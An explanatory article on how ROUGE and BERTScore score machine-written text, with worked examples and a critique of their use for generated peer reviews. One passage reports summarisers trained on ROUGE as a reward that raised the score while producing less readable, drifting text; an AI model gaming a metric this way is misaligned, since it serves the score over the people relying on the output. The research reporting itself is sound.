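# ROUGE and BERTScore: what they measure in summaries, and why they mislead about long generated critiques

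## What is a reference-based score, and how did it come to be used on critiques?

ROUGE and BERTScore are reference-based scores for judging the quality of machine-written text. A person writes an example text, called the reference, and a program computes how closely the machine's text resembles it. Researchers treat the resemblance as a sign of quality. ROUGE began as a measure for summaries, and BERTScore as one for translations and image captions. In the 2020s researchers also began to apply them to critiques, which assess a piece of work and name its strengths, faults and possible improvements. Most often these are peer reviews, the reports that experts write on a scientific paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it.

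### The basic terms

The *candidate* is the machine-written text being evaluated. The *reference* is the text the program compares it with, usually written by a person. For example, if a human reviewer wrote "the study needs a larger sample" and a language model wrote "the study needs a much bigger sample", the reviewer's sentence is the reference and the model's is the candidate.

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. In the example, "study" is a unigram (n = 1) and "the study" is a bigram (n = 2). The candidate and the reference share five unigrams ("the", "study", "needs", "a", "sample") and three bigrams ("the study", "study needs", "needs a").

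*Precision* is the share of the candidate that has a match in the reference. Five of the candidate's seven words match, so its unigram precision is 5/7, or 0.71. *Recall* is the share of the reference that has a match in the candidate, here five words of six, or 0.83. Either number alone is easy to inflate. The two-word candidate "the sample" would have perfect precision, and a candidate that listed thousands of common words would have high recall. The *F1* score therefore combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower one when they differ widely. For the example it is 0.77.

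To test whether such a number tracks quality, researchers collect human ratings of the same texts and compute the correlation between scores and ratings, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. *System-level correlation* measures whether the metric's average scores over a whole test set rank systems in the same order as people's average ratings do. *Text-level correlation* measures whether the metric ranks individual texts as people do, such as two reviews of the same paper. System-level correlation is enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but an author who wants to know whether a particular review is good needs text-level correlation, which is much harder to achieve.

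### From translations to summaries

Scores of this kind started with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. Human evaluation could take weeks or months, but developers needed to know whether each day's changes to their program had helped. The researchers reasoned that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by the n-grams the two shared. They tested BLEU on three commercial translation programs and two human translators, and it ranked the five in the same order as human judges did.

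Papineni and colleagues wrote in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a test corpus. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia", though nothing is wrong with the phrase. They expected such accidents to cancel out, because they affect every system alike and the references come from several translators with different styles. They also warned against comparing scores based on different numbers of references. One human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, with no change in the quality of the translation.

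Two years later, *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) applied the idea to summaries. The setting was the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations with US government funding in which research groups ran their summarisers on the same documents. In 2004, 25 systems took part. Lin asked whether objective evaluation was possible at all, since people differ on what a good summary is. Part of the answer was to collect more references, and Lin found that scores based on several references agreed better with human judgements than scores based on one.

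In that test, Lin checked ROUGE against human coverage scores. The manual procedure that ROUGE was meant to replace had people compare the content of a candidate summary with that of a reference summary, so the human raters were already grading resemblance. High agreement with them is good evidence that ROUGE can stand in for a human comparison of content, but weaker evidence that a summary unlike the reference is bad.

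In *BERTScore* (2019), Zhang, Kishore and colleagues objected that exact matching gives paraphrases too little credit. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". In the sample-size example above, "bigger" gets no credit for meaning "larger". BERTScore instead compares contextual embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to each word based on how the sentence uses it, so words with related meanings count as partial matches. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested the score on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. In translation, it agreed with human judgments better than the older measures did on most comparisons.

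The same tests show that a metric's correlation with human judgments can be much higher across systems than across individual texts. On translations from Czech into English, BLEU's correlation was 0.970 across five systems and 0.233 across individual sentences. BERTScore's F1 did better on both, at 0.990 and 0.404, but the drop was still large. The paper uses a different correlation coefficient for each level, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Anyone who uses one of these scores to grade a single text is relying on the weaker correlation.

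### From summaries to peer reviews

The scores came to be used on critiques through work on summarisation. In *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?*, Yuan, Liu and Neubig (2021) proposed treating a peer review as a summary that also assesses particular aspects of the paper, such as its originality or clarity. They gathered 28,119 reviews of 8,877 machine-learning papers and trained summarisation models on them. Because they treated reviews as summaries, they naturally scored the output with ROUGE and BERTScore.

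Yuan and colleagues claimed less for the scores than later use might suggest. Their paper lists five marks of a good review: a clear stance, broad coverage, reasons for its judgements, factual accuracy and kindness. They devised separate measures for the first four, several of which require a human annotator, and left kindness to future work. ROUGE and BERTScore correspond to none of the five. The paper's overview of metrics puts them under "Others", and the only justification given is that, although human reviewers are imperfect, closeness to them "may be informative".

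Papers in their collection have 3.17 reviews on average, so they also had to decide how to handle several references. They used best-reference scoring, which compares the generated review with each human review separately and keeps the highest score, because a generated review need not be close to all of them. Zhang and colleagues had already done the same with image captions, where each picture had about five reference captions. Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024) adopted the rule for reviews in *REVIEWER2*, explaining that human reviewers of one paper may focus on different aspects of it. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists other work from 2024 that used both scores, including the SEA system by Yu and colleagues and a study by Zhou and colleagues.

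Keeping the maximum instead of the average can change which system wins. Gao and colleagues compared a single model that writes a review straight from the paper with a model that first receives a prompt listing the aspects to discuss. The two had about the same average BERTScore against all the human reviews, but the model with the prompts had the higher best-match score at all six publication venues. Gao and colleagues naturally interpret this as a sign that the single model wrote bland reviews, moderately close to every human review but very close to none. Some of the advantage is also to be expected, because another language model had derived the prompts in this comparison from the human reviews, which gave the winning system a hint about what each reviewer had chosen to discuss.

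Best-reference scoring is clearly fairer to a critique than averaging. It does have some odd consequences, which follow from the arithmetic:

- A candidate that makes one reviewer's best point and another reviewer's best point gets credit for only one of them at a time, and the other half of its text counts as unmatched. BLEU is more generous here, since it lets a candidate match one phrase in one reference and the next phrase in another.
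- An extra reference can raise the maximum and can never lower it, so a paper with five reviews is a slightly easier test than a paper with three. This is the problem that Papineni and colleagues had warned about.
- A sound point that none of the reviewers happened to make earns nothing under either rule.

### The practice in 2026

Five years later, the scores are still regularly used. In *EGTR-Review*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks up scholarly evidence before it writes a review, and their first reported results include ROUGE and BERTScore. Their smaller model beats the strongest structured rival by 0.85 points out of 100 on ROUGE and 1.15 on BERTScore. They acknowledge that no single similarity metric can capture the quality of an open-ended review, and they add other automatic measures, ratings by a language model and expert preferences. *Judgment-Grounded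 Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) uses the two scores to compare generated texts that passed a set of quality checks with texts that failed them.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that generated critiques came to be compared with human reviews because much of the research set out to replace human reviewers, which made similarity a natural thing to measure. They aim instead to assist reviewers, and they mainly test whether a system notices contradictions that they planted in papers. They still report textual similarity to human reviews as a standard benchmark, since it is hard to leave out a number that earlier papers have reported.

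The scores are also still used officially outside peer review. The 2026 round of CLEF, an evaluation conference, included a shared task called LongEval, in which teams answered scientific questions from ten supplied documents per question and had to cite the documents they used. The organisers' headline metrics were ROUGE and BERTScore, computed against a hidden set of reference answers. Michaels and Johnson (2026) describe their entries in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*. Of the runs they compare, the one by GPT-5.5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, scored highest on both metrics but had the lowest citation faithfulness (the share of an answer's claims that the cited documents support) of the four they checked. Its faithfulness was 0.417, against 0.758 for a pipeline that filtered its evidence and removed unsupported citations. That pipeline sometimes declined to answer when the evidence was missing, and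 Michaels and Johnson attribute its lower ROUGE score, 0.126 against 0.132 for their simpler baseline, to these refusals. The faithfulness figures deserve some caution because they come from a single language model judge that nobody had calibrated. The task was also question answering, where a reference answer makes much more sense than it does for a critique.

### The assumption

All of this work assumes that a good text resembles the reference. Wu and colleagues state this outright for peer review, saying that a better generated review will overlap more, in words and in meaning, with the reviews that people wrote.

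For summaries, the premise is reasonable, if imperfect. The source document limits what a summary may contain, and a length limit forces every writer to choose from that material. Lin knew that two competent people would choose somewhat differently. Still, a summary of a flood report that never mentions the flood is bad, and it will usually get a low score.

A critique has no such boundary. The paper under review does not list its own faults, and a reviewer draws on outside knowledge, such as an earlier result that the authors overlooked or a dataset flaw known in the field. One expert may rightly object to the statistics and another to the missing comparison with earlier methods. The reviewer in the earlier example wrote "the study needs a larger sample". If a second reviewer wrote "the authors ignore a rival explanation", both could be correct, and the second complaint could be the more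 serious. Scored against the first, the second has a unigram F1 of 0.33, all of it from "the" and "a". Embeddings can match paraphrases such as "bigger" and "larger", but they don't solve this problem because the second reviewer is making a different point.

A review typically opens with a short summary of the paper and then assesses it, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The logic of summary evaluation still applies to the opening, because all the reviewers are describing the same work and a candidate that describes it correctly should resemble them. But a single score covers both parts, so a candidate could earn a respectable score largely by restating what the paper is about.

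More references would help in principle, because a valid point is more likely to appear in one of twenty reviews than in one of three. Lin cites two studies of how many reference summaries it takes to reach a stable consensus on content. Van Halteren and Teufel found that it took 40 to 50 for the facts in a summary of one text, while Nenkova and Passonneau found that it took five or more for somewhat larger units of content. Those figures are for summaries, where the source limits what anyone can write. The papers that Yuan and colleagues collected have about three reviews each.

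## What does ROUGE count?

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) counts the words and word sequences that a candidate shares with a reference. It is a family of measures, four of which Lin defined in 2004. Most papers now report ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the two texts share.

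Suppose that a human reviewer and two machines each wrote one sentence about the same paper:

- Reference: "The experiments do not support the main claim."
- Candidate A: "The experiments do support the main claim."
- Candidate B: "Its central conclusion lacks empirical backing."

Candidate A says the opposite of what the reviewer said. Candidate B makes much the same point as the reviewer in different words.

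### ROUGE-N

To compute ROUGE-N, a program puts both texts in lower case, drops the punctuation, splits them into words and lists every n-gram in each. For each n-gram it takes the smaller of the two counts, the one in the candidate or the one in the reference, and adds these up. The total is the number of matches. Dividing it by the number of n-grams in the reference gives recall, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes with an explicit minimum. For a single reference the formula is:

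$$R_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_{\text{cand}}(g),\, c_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_{\text{ref}}(g)}$$

Here g runs over the n-grams and c(g) is the number of times g occurs in a text. Precision is the same numerator divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. If M is the number of matches, the F1 score simplifies to 2M divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts.

Taking the minimum is called clipping, and it keeps a candidate's score from rising when it repeats a word more often than the reference does. Without clipping, a candidate consisting of "the" eight times would have perfect precision, because "the" occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping allows two matches out of eight.

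For candidate A, the unigram counts are:

| Word | Count in reference | Count in A | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| main | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Precision is 7/7, or 1, because every word of A has a match. Recall is 7/8, or 0.875. The ROUGE-1 F1 is 14/15, or 0.93.

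The reference has seven bigrams: "the experiments", "experiments do", "do not", "not support", "support the", "the main" and "main claim". Candidate A has six, and five of them match. The missing "not" lowers the score more than it did for ROUGE-1, because A lacks both "do not" and "not support" and instead has "do support", which matches nothing. Precision is 5/6 (0.83), recall is 5/7 (0.71), and the ROUGE-2 F1 is 10/13 (0.77), which is still very high for a sentence that contradicts the reference.

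Candidate B has six words and five bigrams, none of which occurs in the reference, so it scores 0 on both measures. Most paraphrases score a little higher because they share some common words with the original. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives a milder example, with the reference "The weather is cold today" and the candidate "It is freezing today". ROUGE-1 recall is 2/5, or 0.4, because "is" and "today" match, and ROUGE-2 is 0. Neither measure gives any credit for the fact that freezing weather is cold.

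### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-2 counts only pairs of adjacent words that appear in both texts. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words. It uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

A program finds its length by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the candidate, with L equal to 0 whenever i or j is 0. Then:

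$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if word } i \text{ of the reference equals word } j \text{ of the candidate} \\ \max\{L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last cell of the table gives the length of the longest common subsequence. Recall is that length divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is that length divided by the number of words in the candidate.

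Deleting "not" from the reference leaves exactly candidate A, so the LCS has seven words and ROUGE-L gives the same result as ROUGE-1. The three scores together are:

| Measure | Units in reference | Units in A | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0 |

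ROUGE-L's use of word order can separate candidates that ROUGE-2 scores the same. Lin used the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L gives the correct sentence 0.75 and the reversed one 0.5. Lin also noted that the candidate "the gunman police killed" gets only 0.5, because the longest common subsequence can include only one of its two correct fragments.

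That weakness matters more in a text of several sentences, so Lin defined a second, summary-level form of ROUGE-L. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that at least one of these subsequences covers. Suppose a reference sentence consists of the words w1 w2 w3 w4 w5. One candidate sentence shares w1 w2 with it and another shares w1 w3 w5. The union is w1 w2 w3 w5, so four of the five words count as matched. The sum of these matches over all reference sentences is the numerator for both recall and precision.

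The difference can be large for critiques, whose points have no natural order. Suppose the reference is "The sample is small. The writing is clear." and the candidate has the same two sentences in reverse order. If the program treats each text as one long string, the LCS is four of the eight words and ROUGE-L is 0.5. The summary-level form gives 1. In Google's widely used Python package, *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), the two forms are called rougeL and rougeLsum, and by default rougeLsum splits sentences only at line breaks. A researcher who passes in a review as one unbroken paragraph will therefore get the sentence-level result under the summary-level name, unless they turn on the package's option for splitting the text.

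### ROUGE-W and ROUGE-S

The other two measures in Lin's paper are much less common. ROUGE-W is a version of ROUGE-L that gives extra weight to consecutive matches. Lin's example has the reference A B C D E F G and two candidates, A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D. Each has an LCS of four, so ROUGE-L gives both 4/7, or 0.571. ROUGE-W applies a function, such as squaring, to the length of each unbroken run of matches. The first candidate has one run of four, worth 16, and the second has four runs of one, worth 4 in total. Dividing each total by the square of the text's length and taking the square root gives 0.571 for the first and 0.286 for the second.

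ROUGE-S counts *skip-bigrams*, which are pairs of words in their original order with any number of words between them. The reference sentence "police killed the gunman" has six. "Police kill the gunman" shares three of these and scores 0.5, while "the gunman kill police" shares one and scores 0.167. "The gunman police killed" shares two and scores 0.333, although ROUGE-L gives it the same score as "the gunman kill police". In a long text, many skip-bigrams are accidental pairs such as "of in", so Lin suggested limiting the gap to, for instance, four words. ROUGE-SU also counts unigrams, so that a sentence with the right words in reverse order still scores above zero.

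Neither ROUGE-W nor ROUGE-S handles the reversed claim properly. Candidate A matches the reference in a run of three words and a run of four. Squaring the run lengths gives 9 + 16 = 25, for a ROUGE-W F1 of 0.67. All 21 of candidate A's skip-bigrams are among the reference's 28, so its ROUGE-S F1 is 0.86. Candidate B scores 0 on both measures.

### Why recall came first, and why F1 replaced it

The emphasis on recall goes back to 2003, when Lin and Hovy tried BLEU on summaries in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*. BLEU measures precision, but the human assessors at the Document Understanding Conferences were in effect measuring recall. For each unit of a model summary, they marked everything in the machine's summary that shared content with it and recorded whether the marked parts expressed all, most, some or hardly any of the unit. The final score was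 the result divided by the number of units in the model summary. Lin and Hovy wanted an automatic score that would agree with these assessors, so they also put the reference in the denominator.

Lin and Hovy dropped two other features of BLEU. BLEU penalises short translations, but a summary that conveys the same content in fewer words is arguably better, so they suggested giving it a bonus. They set the bonus to 1 in their own experiments, so it had no effect. BLEU also combines the results for n-grams of one to four words in a way that favours long matches. If the reference has "United States of America", a summary with the full name scores higher than one with "United States", though the short form is better in a summary. The combined score is a geometric mean, so a candidate with no matching four-word sequence gets 0 however many single words it matches. Lin and Hovy found that unigrams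 alone agreed better with the assessors than the combined score did, which helps to explain why papers report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 separately.

Recall alone is a sensible measure when all summaries must be about the same length. The conferences set limits such as 100 words, so a system that added one sentence had to leave out another. Without a limit, the easiest way to raise recall is to write more. *Extractive Summarization* (2017) shows this in an extreme case by using each whole source document as its own summary. For the 533 documents of the 2002 conference, the average ROUGE-1 recall against 100-word human summaries was about 91%.

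Neural summarisers made fixed limits less natural, because they learn for themselves when to stop. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) gives this as the reason why earlier work on neural systems had moved to F1 on the full output. Precision falls as a candidate adds unmatched words, so F1 discourages padding. Lin's formulas for ROUGE-L, ROUGE-W and ROUGE-S already allowed for this. They use a general F-measure:

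$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

With β = 1, this is F1. As β grows, the result approaches recall, and the conferences set β so high that only recall counted. For these three measures, the later change from recall to F1 needed only a different value of β. Lin had defined ROUGE-N as recall alone, so changing it to F1 meant adding a precision score, which divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the candidate. F1 reduced the advantage of long outputs, but the score still depended on length, as *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) found for headlines.

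A reader who compares a ROUGE score from 2004 with one from 2024 may be comparing recall with F1. The two are close for candidate A, with recall at 0.88 and F1 at 0.93, but they would be very far apart for the whole-document summaries.

### Settings and software

The formulas don't specify what counts as a word or when two words count as the same. Programs define these differently, so the score for the same pair of texts depends on which program computes it.

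*Stemming* removes word endings so that "claim" and "claims" match. The candidate "The experiment does not support the main claims" means the same as the reference, but without stemming only five of its eight words match, giving a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.625. With the Porter stemmer, which most ROUGE programs use, "experiment" and "claims" also match and the score rises to 0.875, though "does" still doesn't match "do". Stemming sometimes merges unrelated words. For example, the Porter stemmer reduces both "experiment" and "experience" to "experi".

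*Stopword removal* deletes very common words before counting. Lin found that it often improved agreement with human ratings, especially for summaries of several documents, and it removes the credit that unrelated texts get for sharing "the" and "of". But stopword lists typically include "not". With such a list, the reference and candidate A both become "experiments support main claim", so candidate A gets a perfect 1 on every measure even though it reverses the reviewer's judgement. Google left the option out of its package because the original list of about 600 words had no clear licence and contained numbers and the names of days and months, which matter in some texts.

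*Tokenisation* is the splitting of text into words, and the way a program handles even one contraction can change the ROUGE score. The candidate "The experiments don't support the main claim" means the same as the reference. A program that splits only at spaces treats "don't" as one unmatched word, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 12/15, or 0.80. A program that also splits at the apostrophe produces two unmatched words, "don" and "t", which lowers the score to 12/16, or 0.75. A program with rules for English contractions produces "do" and "n't", of which "do" matches, so the score is 14/16, or 0.88. All three scores are lower than candidate A's 0.93.

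Google's default tokeniser discards every character outside the unaccented Latin alphabet and the digits, so it would delete every word of even a perfect summary in Georgian. Hugging Face (2020), a company that hosts open-source machine-learning tools, provides a popular ROUGE function that is a wrapper around Google's package. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that this function can give scores of zero or near zero for languages in non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokeniser.

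These settings have caused problems for researchers. Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) built *CiteBench*, a benchmark for programs that write a scientific paper's descriptions of earlier work. While rebuilding systems from earlier papers, they switched from Hugging Face's ROUGE to files2rouge, a package one of those papers had used, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points out of 100. They traced the difference to stemming, which files2rouge applies by default and Hugging Face does not, and found further effects from tokenisation and stopword removal.

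A three-point difference is large in this field. On one of the benchmark's datasets, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of its input had a ROUGE-L of 13.34, and the best trained model had 16.53. Changing the package therefore moved the score about as much as replacing that baseline with the best model. The change was also more than three times the 0.85-point lead that Qiu and colleagues reported for their peer-review system. A lead of that size can be meaningful if the same program scored every system, but not if an author copied the rival's score from another paper.

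Readers often cannot tell which program produced a ROUGE score. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) audited more than 2,800 papers that used ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and about three quarters of the citations to ROUGE software were to packages with scoring errors. An error in a package usually affects every system in the same table, so the ranking within that table may well still hold, but comparisons across papers are much less safe.

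ROUGE also has a setting for handling several references. Lin's paper specifies best-reference scoring, which keeps the highest score over the references, for every ROUGE measure, long before the work on peer reviews adopted it. Lin's software adds a step called jackknifing. Given four references, it leaves out each one in turn, finds the best score against the remaining three, and averages the four results. This allows a fair comparison with human summaries, since one taken from the reference set can be scored only against the other three. Later users of the software commonly chose a different option, which averages the scores over the references instead of keeping the highest.

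### What is a perfect score?

Schluter (2017) bases part of the argument in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* on an awkward consequence of averaging. Schluter assumes for the sake of argument that ROUGE measures the quality of summaries accurately, and asks what a system is aiming at when it tries to get a high ROUGE score. We should be able to say what the best score is and how close a system has come to it.

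Schluter begins with extractive summarisers, which choose whole sentences from a document up to a length limit. Finding the selection with the highest ROUGE score is proved to be NP-hard, even for a program that has access to the reference. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a network in which every point has exactly three neighbours, the task is to choose k points so that as many points as possible are either chosen or next to a chosen one. Schluter gives each point its own word, and a "sentence" made up of that word and the words of its three neighbours. The reference summary lists every word once. With a limit of 4k words, a summariser can choose k sentences, and its ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the points that these sentences cover.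 A method that always found the best summary quickly would therefore solve the network problem quickly too.

This result has limited practical importance, because a simple greedy method scored about as well as an exact solver in Schluter's tests. The greedy method repeatedly adds the sentence that raises the score most for its length. On news articles from the 2004 conference, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 50.5, and the exact solver reached 49.91. The greedy method could score higher because it was allowed to cut off its last sentence at the length limit. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the greedy method reached 83.57 and the exact solver 84.17.

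More importantly, these ceilings differ widely between datasets. Both methods had access to the reference summaries, so their scores are close to the best that any selection of sentences can achieve. The best ROUGE-1 is about 50 for the news articles, 64 for Wikipedia articles and 84 for the court judgments. A score of 48 would therefore be near the ceiling for the news articles but far below it for the court judgments. The ceiling also depends on the ROUGE variant. On the news articles, the greedy summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 had a ROUGE-2 of only 13.87, while those chosen for ROUGE-2 reached 19.61 but scored about two points lower on ROUGE-1.

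A summariser that writes its own sentences could do better in theory, but when scores are averaged across references, it cannot reach 100 unless all the references contain the same n-grams. For one set of news articles, Schluter counted about 60 stemmed words to match in a single reference and about 160 across all of them. Of those 160, 136 could only count as partial matches.

Human summaries don't come close either. When Schluter scored one human summary of the news articles against the other three, it got 39.92 on ROUGE-1, about ten points below the greedy selections, and 9.39 on ROUGE-2. This is a *human agreement baseline*, the score that one human text gets when other human texts on the same work are its references. Schluter calls this contradictory, since researchers trust people to judge summaries but their ROUGE scores imply that people cannot write good ones.

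The contradiction comes partly from the set-up. The greedy method had seen the references and the human writers had not, so its win is unsurprising. Under Lin's original best-reference rule, a candidate could also get a perfect score by reproducing one of the references word for word. But no system will do that by chance without having seen the reference, so Schluter's main point stands. Once a system scores above the human baseline, a higher ROUGE score is a strange goal, because it means making the system's summaries even more like the references than another person's summary would be.

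Some researchers have trained summarisers directly on ROUGE. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes a system that receives its ROUGE score as a reward, and warns that such training can raise the score without making the text more readable or relevant. According to *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), human raters in the 2017 work consistently placed summaries from models trained on ROUGE-L at the low end for both qualities. The 2019 paper also found that such summaries often began sensibly but drifted into meaningless text as they grew longer. To address the problem, the 2017 paper combined the ROUGE reward with the usual training objective, which raises the probability the summariser gives to each word of the human summary, given the source document and the preceding words. This objective treats the summariser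 as a language model conditioned on the source, and language models capture readability better than counts of shared n-grams do.

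## How does BERTScore compare two texts?

BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, whereas ROUGE counts only exact matches. It uses a language model to turn every word into a list of numbers, finds the closest match for each word in the other text, and averages the similarities. ROUGE gave "Its central conclusion lacks empirical backing" a score of 0 against "The experiments do not support the main claim". BERTScore gives such a sentence partial credit, because "conclusion" is close to "claim" and "backing" is close to "support".

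### From words to numbers

BERTScore first splits both texts into *tokens*, the units that a language model works with. A common word is usually one token. If a word is missing from the model's vocabulary, BERTScore breaks it into pieces, such as "smart" and "er" for "smarter". Each piece counts separately, so a rare technical term can affect the score more than a common word.

The language model then assigns each token its contextual embedding. BERTScore takes its name from BERT, a model that Google trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. BERT has a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every token's embedding using the embeddings of the other tokens. The word "weak" therefore has one embedding in "the evidence is weak" and another in "a cup of weak tea". In RoBERTa-large, the later model that BERTScore uses by default for English, each embedding is a list of 1,024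 numbers.

To compare two embeddings x and y, the program computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two token vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. BERTScore computes it for every pairing of a candidate token with a reference token.

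### Matching and averaging

In this invented example, the candidate is "results unconvincing", the reference is "evidence is weak", and each word is one token. The cosines are:

| | evidence | is | weak | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| results | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| unconvincing | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Highest in column | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.74 | |

Precision is the average of the row maxima, (0.80 + 0.74)/2 = 0.77. Recall is the average of the column maxima, (0.80 + 0.45 + 0.74)/3 = 0.66. The candidate's F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.71, while its ROUGE score would be 0.

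In general, let s(i, j) be the cosine between candidate token i and reference token j, with m tokens in the candidate and k in the reference. Then:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s(i,j) \qquad R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i}\, s(i,j)$$

These formulas give every token some credit, unlike ROUGE, which gives none to an unmatched word. The candidate has nothing that corresponds to "is", but "is" still adds 0.45 to the sum for recall because its closest match is "results".

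The matching is *greedy*, so each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text, even if other tokens are already paired with it. ROUGE uses clipping to keep a repeated word from being counted as extra matches, but BERTScore has no equivalent. In the example, "results" is the best match for both "evidence" and "is". If the embedding of "results" stayed the same, a candidate containing only that word would have a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.67, not far below the full candidate's F1 of 0.71.

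A stricter method would limit how much each token can be matched. MoverScore, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, does this by giving each word a limited weight and finding the shortest total distance needed to move one text's weight onto the other's. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on translated sentences. With the same BERT model and no other refinements, greedy matching agreed better with human ratings than the single-word version of MoverScore in all seven language pairs, for example 0.659 against 0.628 for Czech. The simpler method therefore seems good enough for sentences, but the comparison didn't include reviews of several hundred words, where a single token has many more chances to serve as a match.

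### Giving rare words more weight

By default, "is" counts as much as "evidence". BERTScore has an optional setting that weights each token by its *inverse document frequency* (idf), which is high for tokens that occur in few of the references in a test set:

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{\text{number of references}}\right)$$

Suppose a test set has 100 references, of which 60 contain "is", 10 contain "evidence" and 5 contain "weak". Ignoring a small correction for unseen tokens, the weights are 0.51, 2.30 and 3.00. Weighting raises the example's recall from 0.66 to 0.74, because the poor match for "is" now has little effect.

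This weighting could help with peer reviews by reducing the influence of words like "paper" and "authors", which appear in nearly every review. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave translation scores a small benefit in some cases and none in others, so they left it off in most of their experiments. It needs a reasonably large set of references. With only one reference, every token in it occurs in 100% of the references and gets a weight of zero.

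### Which model, and which layer?

BERTScore is a family of scores, because it can use any model that produces contextual embeddings. The choice of model considerably affects how well the scores match human ratings. On Czech-to-English sentences from 2017, the correlation between the unweighted F1 and human ratings ranged from 0.595 with the weakest model that Zhang and colleagues tried to 0.722 with the strongest. The strongest was a version of RoBERTa-large with extra training on judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The standard RoBERTa-large reached 0.710.

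Each layer of a model also has its own embeddings. Scores from the middle layers consistently correlated much better with human ratings than scores from the last layer. Zhang and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using human ratings of translated sentences from 2016, which gave layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT. These defaults suit translations, but a different layer could well be best for comparing two critiques.

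In *bert-score 0.3.13*, a software release that followed the paper, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) support about 130 models and recommend a newer one, DeBERTa, over the default. A separate setting for scientific English uses SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers. Two studies of peer reviews can therefore both report "BERTScore" but use different models. The choice of model also determines how much text the program can compare, since RoBERTa-large accepts only 510 tokens of a text.

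### Why paraphrases gain, and why conflicting claims can match

A language model that learns to predict words from their surroundings gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar surroundings. "Results" and "findings" can both appear between "the study's" and "suggest that", so their embeddings are similar. BERTScore compares embeddings, so it can give a high score to a paraphrase.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' German-to-English translation examples, the reference has "opinion in Hungary" and the candidate has "Hungarian view". When they ranked 560 such pairs from most to least similar, this pair came 23rd by human ratings, 96th by BERTScore and 465th by BLEU. BERTScore improved on BLEU much less for a freer paraphrase. The reference "Currently the majority of staff are men" and the candidate "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" came 77th by human ratings, 525th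 by BERTScore and 553rd by BLEU. Critics who make the same point about a paper often differ in wording at least as much as these two sentences do.

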